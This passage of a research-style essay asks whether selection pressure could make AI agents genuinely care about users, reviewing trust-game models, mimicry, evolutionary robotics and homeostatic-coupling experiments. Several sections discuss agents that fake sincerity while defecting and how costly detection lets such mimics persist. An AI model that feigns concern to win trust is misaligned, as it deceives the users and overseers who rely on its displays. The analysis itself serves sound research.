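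Perspective-taking benefits an individual by bringing their opinions into line with other people's. They then refuse to help mostly those whom others would also refuse, and so keep a good reputation. But this advantage may not appear until others take perspectives too. Under a strict norm, on which it is bad to help a bad person and good to refuse one, opinions in a population with no perspective-taking become as random as independent coin tosses. A lone perspective-taker there thinks well of more people and makes more sacrifices to help them, but still has only an even chance of being thought good.

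In this model, "empathy" means only cognitive empathy about what the other person believed about a third party. It does not involve anyone's distress, and a judge who takes Ann's perspective need not care what happens to her or to Ben. The model gives reason to expect fairer reviewers in a society of agents that review one another's work. That would be a real gain in contextual sensitivity, but it would not amount to concern.

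### Emotions that guarantee a promise

Selection can favour concern rather than its appearance if others can see what an agent is like inside. The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions are valuable because others can see them. In the summary of *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he writes that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other.

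Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate the argument with a trust game. One player, the trustor, has 3 euros and can keep them or hand them over to the other player, the trustee. If the trustor hands them over, they double to 6, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A selfish trustee would send back nothing. The trustor foresees this and keeps the money, so the trustee gets nothing. A trustee who would feel too guilty to keep it all sends back 4. If the trustor knows this, it hands over the money and ends with 4 instead of 3, while the trustee ends with 2 instead of 0. The trustee therefore benefits from being known as someone who will send money back, even though sending it back always leaves the trustee with less.

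The emotion has to be real at the moment of repayment, because by then the trustee has the money and a calculating agent would keep it. This is the best argument for the user-choice route, since a trustor who can choose between two trustees will pick the one with a conscience. The mechanism requires neither kinship nor repeated meetings. But it also favours less attractive commitments. Someone known to fly into a rage at a low offer, and to reject it at their own expense, will receive better offers.

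But mimics evolve too. A trustee that blushes and looks sincere but keeps the money gets 6 euros, while an honest one gets 2. If trustors can't tell them apart, mimics multiply. Handing over the money pays on average only while more than three-quarters of trustees are honest, since 4 euros times the chance of meeting an honest trustee must exceed the 3 euros the trustor already has. Once the honest share falls below that, trustors keep their money, and honest trustees and mimics both get nothing.

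Detection can reverse this. Suppose trustors recognise a mimic in advance with probability d and never mistake an honest trustee for one. The mimic then averages 6(1 − d), which is less than 2 once d is above two-thirds. But if a perfect check costs 0.30 euros and avoids a loss of 3, it pays only when more than 10 percent of trustees are mimics. Below that share, trustors don't check, and each mimic gets 6 euros again. A minority of mimics can therefore persist even when a perfect test is available, as long as the test costs something.

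Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that a mutant which only seems committed would have an advantage, but then set the problem aside. They note that people do return money to strangers who trusted them and do reject unfair offers, and conclude that commitment must somehow have evolved. That inference is reasonable for humans, but it gives no reason to expect commitment to evolve the same way in a new population of agents. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, go further. They reject the game-theoretic model behind Frank's theory and ask how much of the theory holds without it.

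*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* answers the mimicry problem by arguing that a social emotion causes both the cooperative behaviour and its visible marker, so a mutation cannot remove the cooperation without also changing the marker. If guilt causes both blushing and repayment, for example, there is no easy way to keep only the blush. This works only while the behaviour and the marker share a cause, and selection would favour any variant that showed the marker without cooperating.

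A language-model agent seems a poor candidate for this kind of tie, since it deals with users in text and can write a warm sentence whatever it is about to do. Khan (2025), in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, has the same doubt about human speech. People give themselves away through indirect cues, and keeping up a false front takes effort, so it may be easier to be cooperative than to pretend to be. But people can easily lie about their moral views, so Khan relies mainly on reputation to keep them to their word. Agents would need something as hard to fake as a blush, such as a record of past conduct that they cannot edit, or internal states that others can inspect.

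### When concern is the cheaper solution

When concern and its rivals lead to the same behaviour, selection favours the least complex of them. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) compares agents that play a fixed action in each game with agents that work out their best move from a utility function, which may give some weight to the partner's payoff. In a single game, the fixed action wins if working out the best move carries any fitness penalty. Across several games, the fixed-action agent needs a separate setting for each game, whereas the utility-maximising agent uses the same weight in all of them. If the penalty for each extra setting is large enough, an agent that cares about its partner's payoff is stable.

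The simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues used ten agents and two games at a time. In three of the four experiments, the penalty for each setting was 100 or 200 times the penalty for working out a best move. They concede that the penalty needed to make concern stable might look unrealistically large. When the two games were nearly alike, one fixed action worked for both and concern did not evolve. When the agents' actions mostly harmed their partners, the weight that evolved was negative, which is spite. The model also assumes that agents can see each other's preferences, so it does not solve the mimicry problem. The penalty for keeping separate rules will depend on what stores them, and a compact genome has less room for them than a large neural network.

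Deliberation also takes effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* suggests that human ancestors rarely had the chance to waste help on outsiders. Simple, undiscriminating concern may therefore have been more efficient than working out each time who was kin or would return the favour. On this view, someone who sends money to starving children abroad is acting on an instinct that once benefited relatives and neighbours but now misfires. The entry calls such explanations largely speculative.

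Misfiring of this kind is the most promising way for agents to come to care about users as a true by-product. Concern would evolve among agents because it benefited them there, and would extend to users because distinguishing users from agents brought too little benefit to justify the effort. But this requires encounters with users to be rare, as encounters with outsiders were for human ancestors. In the I-Coin economy, every agent deals with users all the time and can easily distinguish them from agents, so any help wasted on them would be a constant loss.

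Repeated contact favours honest conduct. A mimic in the trust game takes 6 euros once and is never trusted again, while an honest trustee earns 2 at every meeting and is ahead after the fourth. A calculating trustee does better than either if it repays until the last meeting and then keeps everything, but it has to know which meeting is the last. If it cheats early, it gains 4 euros but loses 2 for each meeting that would have followed, so it ends up behind if three or more remained. The harder the end is to predict, and the more effort the prediction takes, the better it is not to want to cheat. Large temptations may be too rare for repeated contact to have this effect, though. Akdeniz and van Veelen observe that even people who meet constantly may only very rarely get a chance to rescue or betray each other.

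Selection is therefore most likely to favour concern when agents deal with the same partners for a long time, face problems too varied for a list of rules, have little time to calculate, and are likely to be caught if they cheat. It is less likely to do so when an agent answers short, similar questions from strangers who cannot check the answers, because a fixed polite manner then takes the least effort.

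## Has helping evolved in artificial agents that start from nothing?

Agents not trained on human text have evolved to help each other in several simulations. They have mostly helped their own offspring and copies of themselves, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

These simulations matter for the hypothesis because their agents began as random numbers or random bytes, so unlike language models, they had no human kindness to copy. But their designers still chose what the agents could sense and do, and sometimes made helping one of the available actions.

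### Parents that feed their young

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) put 2,000 agents in a world of 100 by 100 tiles where plants grew at random. Each agent had a small neural network that took its surroundings as input and produced a probability for each possible action. The first agents' weights were random, and every agent's weights stayed fixed for life, so no agent could learn. A child inherited only its parent's weights, with a little random noise added.

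A newborn had 65 units of energy. It lost 0.1 at every time step and another 1 for any action except idling, and it died if its energy fell below zero. Eating a plant added 20. An agent with at least 85 could use 30 to produce a child, as long as the population was below 2,500. No score determined who reproduced. A newborn that acted at every step and found no food would die in about 60 steps, before its infancy ended at 100.

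The designers supplied an action called "feed", which moved one plant's worth of energy to the agent directly in front. They also let each agent see whether another agent was an infant and whether it was the agent's own child. The rules did not reward agents for using this information, and feeding a child did not help the parent survive.

A child is almost a copy of its parent, so r is close to 1, and Hamilton's rule predicts feeding whenever the energy is worth more to the child than to the parent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied this difference by making life harder only for infants. Depending on the run, infants got less energy from a plant, often failed when they tried to eat, or often failed when they tried to move. Each setting had 20 runs of 500,000 steps. To estimate the benefit of feeding, they compared the lifespans of infants that had received food from another agent with those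 of infants that had not.

An infant that can hardly move stays near its parent, which might then feed it often by accident. The researchers therefore measured selectivity like this:

selectivity = (feedings of own offspring ÷ all feedings) − (times facing own offspring ÷ times facing any agent)

Suppose 60 percent of feedings go to the feeder's own offspring, but an agent's own offspring make up 40 percent of the agents it finds in front of it. Selectivity is then 0.2. It would be zero if agents fed whoever was in front of them.

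Both the amount of feeding and its selectivity rose with the estimated benefit. The table gives R², the share of the variation between runs that each relationship accounts for. R² is unrelated to the r in Hamilton's rule. The first two columns use the logarithms of amount and selectivity.

| What was harder for infants | Amount against benefit | Selectivity against benefit | Amount against selectivity |
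|---|---|---|---|
| Getting energy from food | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Eating | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Moving | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| All runs together | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

All the relationships are positive and statistically significant, but benefit explains only a quarter of the variation in feeding and less of the variation in selectivity. The estimate of benefit is also rough, because an infant that dies at once has little time to be fed, so fed infants would live longer on average even if the food were useless.

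Two further sets of runs give better evidence about the mechanism. In one, the researchers removed the marker that identified an agent's own children. In the other, they kept the marker but had each child appear at a random spot instead of next to its parent. Both changes weakened the link between benefit and feeding, and random birth locations weakened it considerably more. The bias in the estimate should be present in these runs too, so it can't easily explain the difference.

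Living near relatives therefore mattered more than recognising them. If children stay close to where they were born, an agent that feeds any nearby infant will mostly feed its own. Rats seem to rely on a similar shortcut when they help the kind of rat they grew up with. However, random birth locations make neighbours less likely to be relatives and also leave a parent with few chances to feed a child it could recognise.

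This is selection in the full sense, and it produced help that left the helper worse off and that nobody had rewarded. It also produced some contextual sensitivity, because agents treated their own offspring differently from others. But agents could not see how much energy another agent had, so they could not respond to how hungry it was.

### Robots that share food and robots that hide it

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) is an older experiment with more control and less realism. It simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that had to push food items to a white wall. Each robot inherited the 33 connection weights of its neural network. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot that kept the reward got c points. If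 it shared the reward, it got nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their weights.

The experimenters set r by cloning robots. A group of eight clones had an r of 1, and a group of seven clones plus one unrelated robot had an r of about 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each combination.

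Robots shared about half their items at the start, since their weights were random. Sharing then rose where r was greater than c/b and fell where r was smaller. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed around half on average, but the separate populations came to differ widely. When a shared item gave the rest of the group 100 times what the robot that found it gave up, the highest ratio tested, related robots shared nearly everything and unrelated ones shared almost nothing.

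The experiment tested whether Hamilton's rule still works when genes act through a neural network. Fixing b, c and r did not guarantee that it would, because Hamilton's derivation assumes that mutations have small effects that add up. In one treatment, 40 percent of the mutations the team tried changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and most of them had different effects depending on another gene. The rule still predicted the outcome. But the sharing was crude, because a robot could not choose which groupmate to help or check whether any of them needed it.

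*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes another experiment with the same type of robot, in which some food tokens were too heavy for one robot to push. Groups of related robots evolved to push the heavy tokens together, even though this lowered their individual scores, while unrelated robots kept to the small tokens they could push alone.

Unrelated robots can go beyond refusing to share and evolve to suppress information. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes an experiment in which ten simulated robots looked for food in an arena that also contained poison, which looked the same from a distance. Robots gained points for time at the food and lost points for time at the poison, and the top 20 percent of the whole population supplied the next generation.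 Each robot could also emit blue light without penalty and see the light of others. Their initial weights were random, so at first they flashed at random.

As the robots became better at finding food and staying there, blue light collected around the food, and other robots evolved to move towards it. This help was a by-product of foraging that nobody had selected for, and in that respect it is the closest result in these experiments to what the hypothesis predicts for empathy. But only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that lit up there attracted competitors. The information in the light peaked in generation 16 and then dropped steeply for about 30 generations. By the end, 61.5 percent of the robots never lit up near food.

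Some robots still lit up near the food, and 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. As fewer robots revealed the food, blue light became a poorer guide to it and other robots followed it less. Lighting up then harmed a robot less, so selection against it weakened. Helpful by-products can therefore survive in a competitive population, but here they survived best when they gave other robots little help.

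### Freeing a stuck partner

In the experiments described so far, helping was either a ready-made action or an accident. In André and Nolfi's *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots had to put it together from ordinary movements. Two simulated robots foraged in the same arena. Occasionally, one got stuck and turned from green to blue. It would eventually come free on its own, but did so five times faster if its partner drove up close and waited. Helping took time away from the partner's foraging, and the number of food items a robot gathered determined how many copies it left.

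André and Nolfi evolved ten populations in which each robot's partner was a clone and ten in which it was a random member of the population. After 500 generations, the clones foraged until they saw a stuck partner, then went to free it. They helped about four times as often as they did when the experimenters made the partner invisible, so they were responding to the sight of it. The unrelated robots avoided a stuck partner when they saw one, because a collision could reduce their foraging time. As a result, they freed it less often than they would have if they couldn't see it.

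This is better evidence of sensitivity to need than the feeding experiment, since the helpers reacted to a partner's trouble and not only to the partner's identity. However, the designers made the trouble very easy to see and gave both kinds of robot the ability to notice it. Relatedness determined what the robots used that ability for.

Trivers argued that unrelated animals can also gain by returning favours. These robots kept the same partner throughout a trial, and the experimenters gave a new set of them an extra input showing how often the partner had helped. Reciprocity did not evolve in any of the ten populations over 2,000 generations.

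Reciprocity was possible and beneficial for the robots, but hard to reach by mutation. André and Nolfi bred a reciprocating robot by rewarding it for helping helpful partners and penalising it for helping unhelpful ones. When they kept adding about one such robot per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity took hold in all 15 runs. But the most similar selfish and reciprocating robots they could produce differed in 15 places in their networks, and robots partway between the two did badly. Some focused so much on their partner that they neglected to eat, and others bumped into it and couldn't get away. A partial reciprocator also gains nothing from its efforts until there are other reciprocators to meet.

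This is a serious problem for arguments that concern will evolve simply because it would be beneficial. The game theory in the previous section compares finished strategies and mostly leaves out how a population would reach them. Language models might reach such strategies more easily, because their training text already describes people returning favours. But selection would then be spreading a disposition that came from human text.

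The same experiment bears on whether care for relatives could extend to non-relatives. André and Nolfi started ten populations with robots bred to help any partner in need, then paired them with unrelated partners. Selection quickly reduced the helping before the robots could evolve to make it conditional. These robots met unrelated partners all the time, much as agents in the I-Coin economy would meet users.

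### Restraint between strangers

An experiment in *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) appears to break the pattern. It began with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code. In every round, the simulator gave each program 24 units of energy, paired it with another at random, and ran both at once in a single stretch of memory. Each instruction used one unit of energy, and the program with more energy ran faster. There was no command for reproduction, so a program could multiply only if its code happened to copy itself over its partner. Programs that did this soon appeared.

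The designers supplied an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but loses a fifth of it in the transfer. Stealing always benefits the program that does it at first. The programs still evolved to steal little, even though they met at random and could not remember one another. A program that drains the pair's energy by stealing slows down and may run out before it finishes copying itself. Programs that don't steal save up energy, which makes them faster in later meetings. In one recorded case, such a program stopped a stealing program partway and overwrote its code. Programs that steal did not disappear, and in a set of runs that varied the amount stolen, they made up between 8 and 31 percent of the population on average.

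Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to work out why cooperation survived even though programs met at random. If two programs interact first and the winner then copies itself, programs that steal take over. If the copying comes first, the partners are identical by the time either can steal. Although they met at random, r between them is now 1, so this version fits Hamilton's rule. Cooperation also won in a third version, where energy saved from earlier rounds determined which program would copy itself before the exchange took place. The timing of reproduction can therefore help sustain cooperation, as kinship does elsewhere.

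In a harder test, the programs could earn energy by doing sums. Two programs that both did a joint sum earned 6 times the ordinary ration each, and two that each did their own earned 5 times. If one did the joint sum and its partner then did its own, the first earned 2 times the ration and the partner 7 times. When free energy was scarce, the programs came to favour the joint sum. Scarcity also made them do more sums of both kinds. This gives the hypothesis some support on one point, that need can drive agents to do useful work, even jointly.

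The study provides little evidence about empathy, because "cooperation" in the main experiment means not stealing, and a cooperative program still reproduces by erasing its neighbour. Populations that mixed at random did well only while every program received the same energy. When some places had much more energy than others, these populations stayed simple and energy-poor, and only those whose programs interacted with their immediate neighbours did well.

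### Larger worlds with no way to give

Helping might also need more agents, or a richer world, than these experiments provided. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, is the largest recent attempt. It evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents with no reward and no stated objective. Each agent had its own small network, which changed only by mutation from parent to child. Agents had to find water, energy and a material called biomass, which they needed to reproduce.

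Agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland for biomass and return to the water. On a map with a simple beach, this happened in every run in worlds of 256 by 256 cells or larger, while smaller populations were more likely to die out. Other coastlines were harder, such as a lake shore, where no single direction always leads back to water. Only two of four populations evolved this behavior there, even in a world of 512 by 512 cells. Agents that could see evolved to attack less often than blind ones and to kill more reliably, succeeding in about three-quarters of their attacks.

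Agents could not evolve to feed one another because the designers had given them an attack but no action for giving. A parent did pass resources to its child, but the amount was fixed, so selection could not make parents more or less generous. The project shows that survival pressure without a goal can produce foraging and predation, but it did not test whether such pressure can produce helping. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article for the institute, reports that the team plans to spread its worlds over many processors, hoping to see behaviour as advanced as that of an octopus or a bird. More processors will not produce generosity unless the designers also add a way to give.

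*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) uses the opposite design, in which energy flows automatically from the richer to the poorer of any two agents that touch. These transfers increased over the generations, though the researchers had not selected groups for them directly. But a poor agent can increase transfers by chasing rich ones, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that agents became more generous.

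### What do the agents come to want?

The experiments with offspring and clones leave little doubt that selection can produce costly help in agents that start with random weights. It is mostly unknown whether selection also produced empathy, because the researchers measured the agents' behavior and not its internal causes. A network can output "feed" whenever it sees its own infant without having any inner state that responds to the infant's hunger.

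Two teams came closer by letting the agents' inner rewards evolve. In Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, each agent had one network for choosing actions and another for producing an inner reward. Within its lifetime the agent learned to act in whatever way brought it the most total reward, which was

total reward = reward from the game + inner reward

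The inner reward depended on how much each player had recently earned. The network that computed this reward started with no useful settings, and evolution adjusted it over many games. Learned behaviour also passed to copies, so the experiment did not test inherited motives alone.

Agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, they collected apples that grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only near apples that the players had left unpicked. Agents with no inner reward collected almost no apples in Cleanup and stripped the orchard in Harvest. Wang and colleagues then varied which agents played together and whose success they used to select inner rewards.

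| Who played together | Inner reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | Each agent's own, selected for that agent's score | No improvement in Cleanup, some in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No improvement |
| Cooperators with cooperators | Each agent's own, selected for that agent's score | High scores in both games |
| Random players | One shared by all five, selected for the group's total score | High scores in both games |

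The top row is closest to the I-Coin economy, where each agent's survival depends on its own balance. Under those conditions, the inner rewards evolved to be selfish. They came to benefit others only when cooperators were matched with each other or when selection acted on whole groups. Matching cooperators was not enough on its own, because agents without an inner reward gained nothing from it.

Wang and colleagues also examined the shared networks that had evolved, and concluded that agents in Cleanup found it rewarding when other players earned apples. This is the best evidence in these experiments for an evolved motive resembling empathic concern. The motive works much like the altruist's utility function in the previous section, which adds some of a partner's payoff to the agent's own. The evolved reward in Harvest was more complicated, perhaps because players also have to keep others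 from taking too much.

The designers' choices account for much of the helping. They gave each agent the exact earnings of all the others, so no agent had to infer how another was doing. They also selected the shared networks for group success, which is close to training for cooperation. Other researchers go further and program in a link between one agent's welfare and another's. The agents in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) receive part of each other's reward in proportion to their genetic similarity, and those in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) have internal states tied directly to a partner's.

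In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) kept selection at the level of the individual, with no score for group success. They simulated prey that ate food scattered around an arena and predators that ate the prey. Animals of both kinds died if they ran out of energy and reproduced more often when they had plenty. Each inherited four numbers, which set how rewarding it found eating, moving, being near prey and being near a predator. The numbers started close to zero. Every newborn learned its behaviour from scratch, guided by its inherited rewards.

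In most runs, prey evolved to find predators unpleasant, which the researchers call fear. They also usually evolved to find other prey pleasant, so they stayed together. In two of the five main runs, most prey had no fear and relied on staying together instead. In another, the population split into a sociable line and a fearful, more solitary one, and the fearful line eventually became larger. Better-equipped predators made prey both more fearful and more sociable.

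By contrast, when food grew back more slowly, more of the prey evolved to dislike being near each other. The same happened when the researchers replaced the predators with fixed pits that drained energy. The prey didn't evolve to dislike the pits, because food tended to collect around them.

This result fits poorly with the scarcity route, which expects agents that go hungry together to grow closer. Here the threat of predators brought the prey together, but food shortages made them competitors. The evidence is thin, with five completed runs per condition. Fewer predators also survived when food was short, which gave the prey less reason to seek safety in numbers. Even the sociable prey evolved only a preference for having others nearby. They could not feed or rescue one another, and their inherited rewards did not depend on whether a neighbour was thriving or starving.

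## Does shared vulnerability produce empathy?

In the most direct test so far, agents that could go hungry did not share food with a hungry partner, even when they could see its hunger. They shared only after the experimenters made the partner's hunger part of each agent's own motivation. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that shared vulnerability alone produces empathy.

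### Machines with something to lose

The serious form of the argument comes from neuroscience. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from homeostasis, the way a living body keeps its internal state within the limits it needs to survive. They regard feelings as the mental expression of how well that is going. They propose machines that regulate themselves in a similar way, using soft robotics, in which engineers build bodies from flexible materials that can sense damage. A machine with its own condition to protect would have a source of motivation, and so might care about what it does.

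That gives a machine a stake in its own survival, but not in anyone else's. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, extended the argument to empathy. They objected that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses while overlooking affect. They thought this omission would promote sociopathic behaviour, and argued that to prevent it, AI has to be artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

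Even if empathy requires vulnerability, it doesn't follow that vulnerability is enough to produce it. Damasio adds a further condition. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* quotes him as wanting an empathic AI to "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". For empathy to arise from scarcity, vulnerable agents would have to start behaving this way without anyone building that behavior in.

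### The food-sharing experiment

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They based their simplest task on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food. The other, the partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at every step and stays low until the agent eats. At each step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which does the same for its partner. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

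The possessor learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to repeat those that bring reward. Its reward was any fall in its drive, a number measuring how far its state was from where it should be. The drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.00 when it was low. In some runs, Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive at half weight:

D = D_self + wD_partner, with w = 0.5

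In homeostatic coupling, an agent is driven to keep both its own state and a partner's state in range. The study trained 20 possessors in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Sees partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
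| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mostly when the partner needed it |

The arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing the food leaves the possessor with a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.95, or about 0.3. Without coupling, passing brings no reward to offset this, so the possessor eats. Seeing the partner's hunger doesn't change its choice, because that hunger doesn't affect its reward. With coupling, feeding the partner lowers the possessor's drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.5, so passing is clearly better. If both are hungry, the possessor does better to eat first.

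A coupled possessor that can't see its partner has to guess whether the partner is hungry. A well-fed possessor that looks one step ahead should pass the food once the chance of hunger exceeds about 11 percent. The chance exceeds that level after only two steps without feeding the partner, so the possessor gives often and wastes much of what it gives. Coupling therefore produced the motive to help, but an agent also needed to observe its partner to show both affective empathy and contextual sensitivity.

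Yoshida and Man's own analysis shows that, in this first task, eating is always best for a possessor concerned only with its own energy, so the failure to share without coupling was built into the task. They also tried two tasks in which agents move about. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In the other, both agents roamed an open field, and occasional accidents left one unable to move until its partner brought food. In both tasks, agents helped only under coupling.

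The two agents in the open field also shared one neural network, which learned from the experience of both. Clones in André and Nolfi's experiment evolved to free each other, but the open-field agents did not learn to help without coupling. This is probably because training credited each agent only with its own reward, so it got none for feeding a copy of itself.

### Learning to read a partner

Until this point, agents had direct access to a partner's energy level. Yoshida and Man then removed this access and gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that changed with its energy. Every agent used the same fixed rule to turn energy into expression, much as members of one species show pain in similar ways.

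The possessor had access to both its own energy level and its own expression, so it could learn to estimate the first from the second. It did this with a small network, the self-decoder, trained to reduce the squared error of its estimates. The possessor then applied the same network to its partner's expression to estimate the partner's energy. In the coupled conditions, this estimate replaced the partner's true state in the drive equation.

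The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the row of five squares. Here, possessors that observed their partner received the decoded estimate instead of the raw expression.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 | 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An agent in this task loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so a partner that started at the ideal level of 0 and never ate would last 333 steps. Possessors that could read their partner but were not coupled to it did little better. Coupling prolonged survival even with an untrained decoder, which Yoshida and Man could not fully explain. The averages for coupled agents also had wide margins, of several hundred steps either way.

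The self-decoder gives the scarcity route some support because it learns from states the agent has been in itself. An agent that has never been short of energy has no examples from which to learn what shortage looks like. This may partly explain why rats that had felt shocks were more likely to avoid shocking others. But this mechanism explains only how hardship could improve cognitive empathy, and only between agents that express their states in similar ways. An I-Coin agent would learn little from having a low balance about how a grieving user writes.

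The experiment also does not separate concern for the partner from relief of the agent's own distress, because feeding the partner was the only way to relieve that distress. The possessor could not look away from its partner's expression, and it could not learn to interpret the expression too favorably, because the decoder's training rewarded accuracy about the possessor's own state.

### Where would the coupling come from?

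Yoshida and Man chose to couple the agents' homeostatic states and fixed the coupling's weight at 0.5, and the agents then learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning. No agent reproduced, so the experiment doesn't show that coupling can evolve. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man concluded that prosocial behaviour needs some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis. That holds for these tasks, but it wouldn't if feeding a partner soon brought the agent food in return.

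The experiment also doesn't show whether vulnerability is needed, because it had no possessor that couldn't go hungry for comparison. According to the drive equation, a possessor with no needs of its own would pass food even more readily, since D_self would never compete with D_partner.

Selection might have produced coupling in the food-sharing task, because the partner's death also ended the possessor's run. A partner that never ate lasted about 20 steps if it started with high energy. The uncoupled possessor had no incentive to prevent this, because once it was well fed, its drive could fall no further and it lost no reward when the run stopped. But if possessors that lasted longer had left more copies, those with coupling could have survived for up to 2,000 steps and would have taken over, even among unrelated agents.

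Hamilton's rule suggests that, without such a shared fate, w should evolve towards the agents' relatedness, r, so the chosen weight of 0.5 would suit full siblings but not strangers. The inner rewards that Wang and colleagues evolved are consistent with this, but their study didn't include a coupling weight between hungry agents. An experimenter could evolve one by starting w at zero, letting it mutate and pass to offspring, and varying how much each agent's survival depends on its partner's.

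In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose a way for coupling to arise without a designer or a gene for it. An agent that can suffer irreversible damage benefits from keeping many future options open, which they call empowerment. Other agents affect those options, so keeping them functioning often benefits the agent too. A vulnerable agent also controls even its own body imperfectly, so it has no sharp boundary between itself and the world. It may come to treat a partner that reliably coordinates with it as an extension of itself.

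On the argument from options, an agent has an instrumental reason to help only while its partner is useful, and an I-Coin neighbour can be worth more dead than alive. The argument from blurred boundaries comes closer to concern, but makes that concern depend on the partner's reliability. A starving neighbour that can no longer do its share is less reliable, so the agent might stop counting it as part of its extended self just when it most needs help.

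Christov-Moore and colleagues offer as support one simulation, in which an agent shared its environment with a pet. The agent's only goal was to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. When its representation of the world included the pet's states, it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more. Nobody had told it to value the pet, but including the pet's states already gave it a stake in the pet's movement, because that movement made the represented states more varied. The goal also concerns variety rather than welfare, so a terrified pet running around might satisfy it just as well. For care between hungry agents, Christov-Moore and colleagues themselves cite Yoshida and Man's finding that observation without coupling was not enough.

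### Does empathy come free with understanding?

Another possibility is that coupling comes automatically with the way minds represent one another. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, notes that a brain gets direct rewards, such as food or pain, in only a small share of the situations it can imagine. It has to learn a reward model that estimates how good or bad other situations would be from their resemblance to familiar ones. An efficient brain also represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in overlapping ways, because keeping them separate would mean learning every concept twice. The reward model therefore gives some of the badness of one's own pain to someone else's, so even a purely selfish creature would start with a little empathy.

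If Millidge's theory is right, the earliest form of concern for others would arise as a by-product, as the hypothesis claims, without anyone having to select for it. Like the perception-action model, the theory also predicts more empathy for those who resemble oneself. Millidge cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who at first responded to pain in both groups and then suppressed the response to the other side. This is consistent with an automatic reaction that learning later restrains, but an evolved reaction would look the same.

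The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the theory in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He points out that tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like tofu don't necessarily like feta, because the two taste different and the brain learns to represent and value them separately. A child who loves tofu may feel hopeful on first seeing feta, but the first bite teaches the child that it's a different food. Eating tofu differs even more from watching a friend eat it, since only eating fills the stomach. Byrnes expects the brain to learn this difference too, so spillover empathy might appear briefly in a baby and then vanish.

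A simple model shows how learning can correct Millidge's spillover. Suppose a learner predicts the pleasure of chocolate by adding two numbers, one for "somebody is eating chocolate" and one for "that somebody is me". If it has only learned from eating its own chocolate, both facts have always been true together, so it may assign half the pleasure to each. When it watches a friend eat, it then predicts half the usual pleasure, which is the spillover. But it feels no pleasure, so the first number falls. The next time it eats chocolate itself, the pleasure is as great as ever, so the second number rises to make up the difference. With enough experience of both, the first number reaches zero and the spillover disappears.

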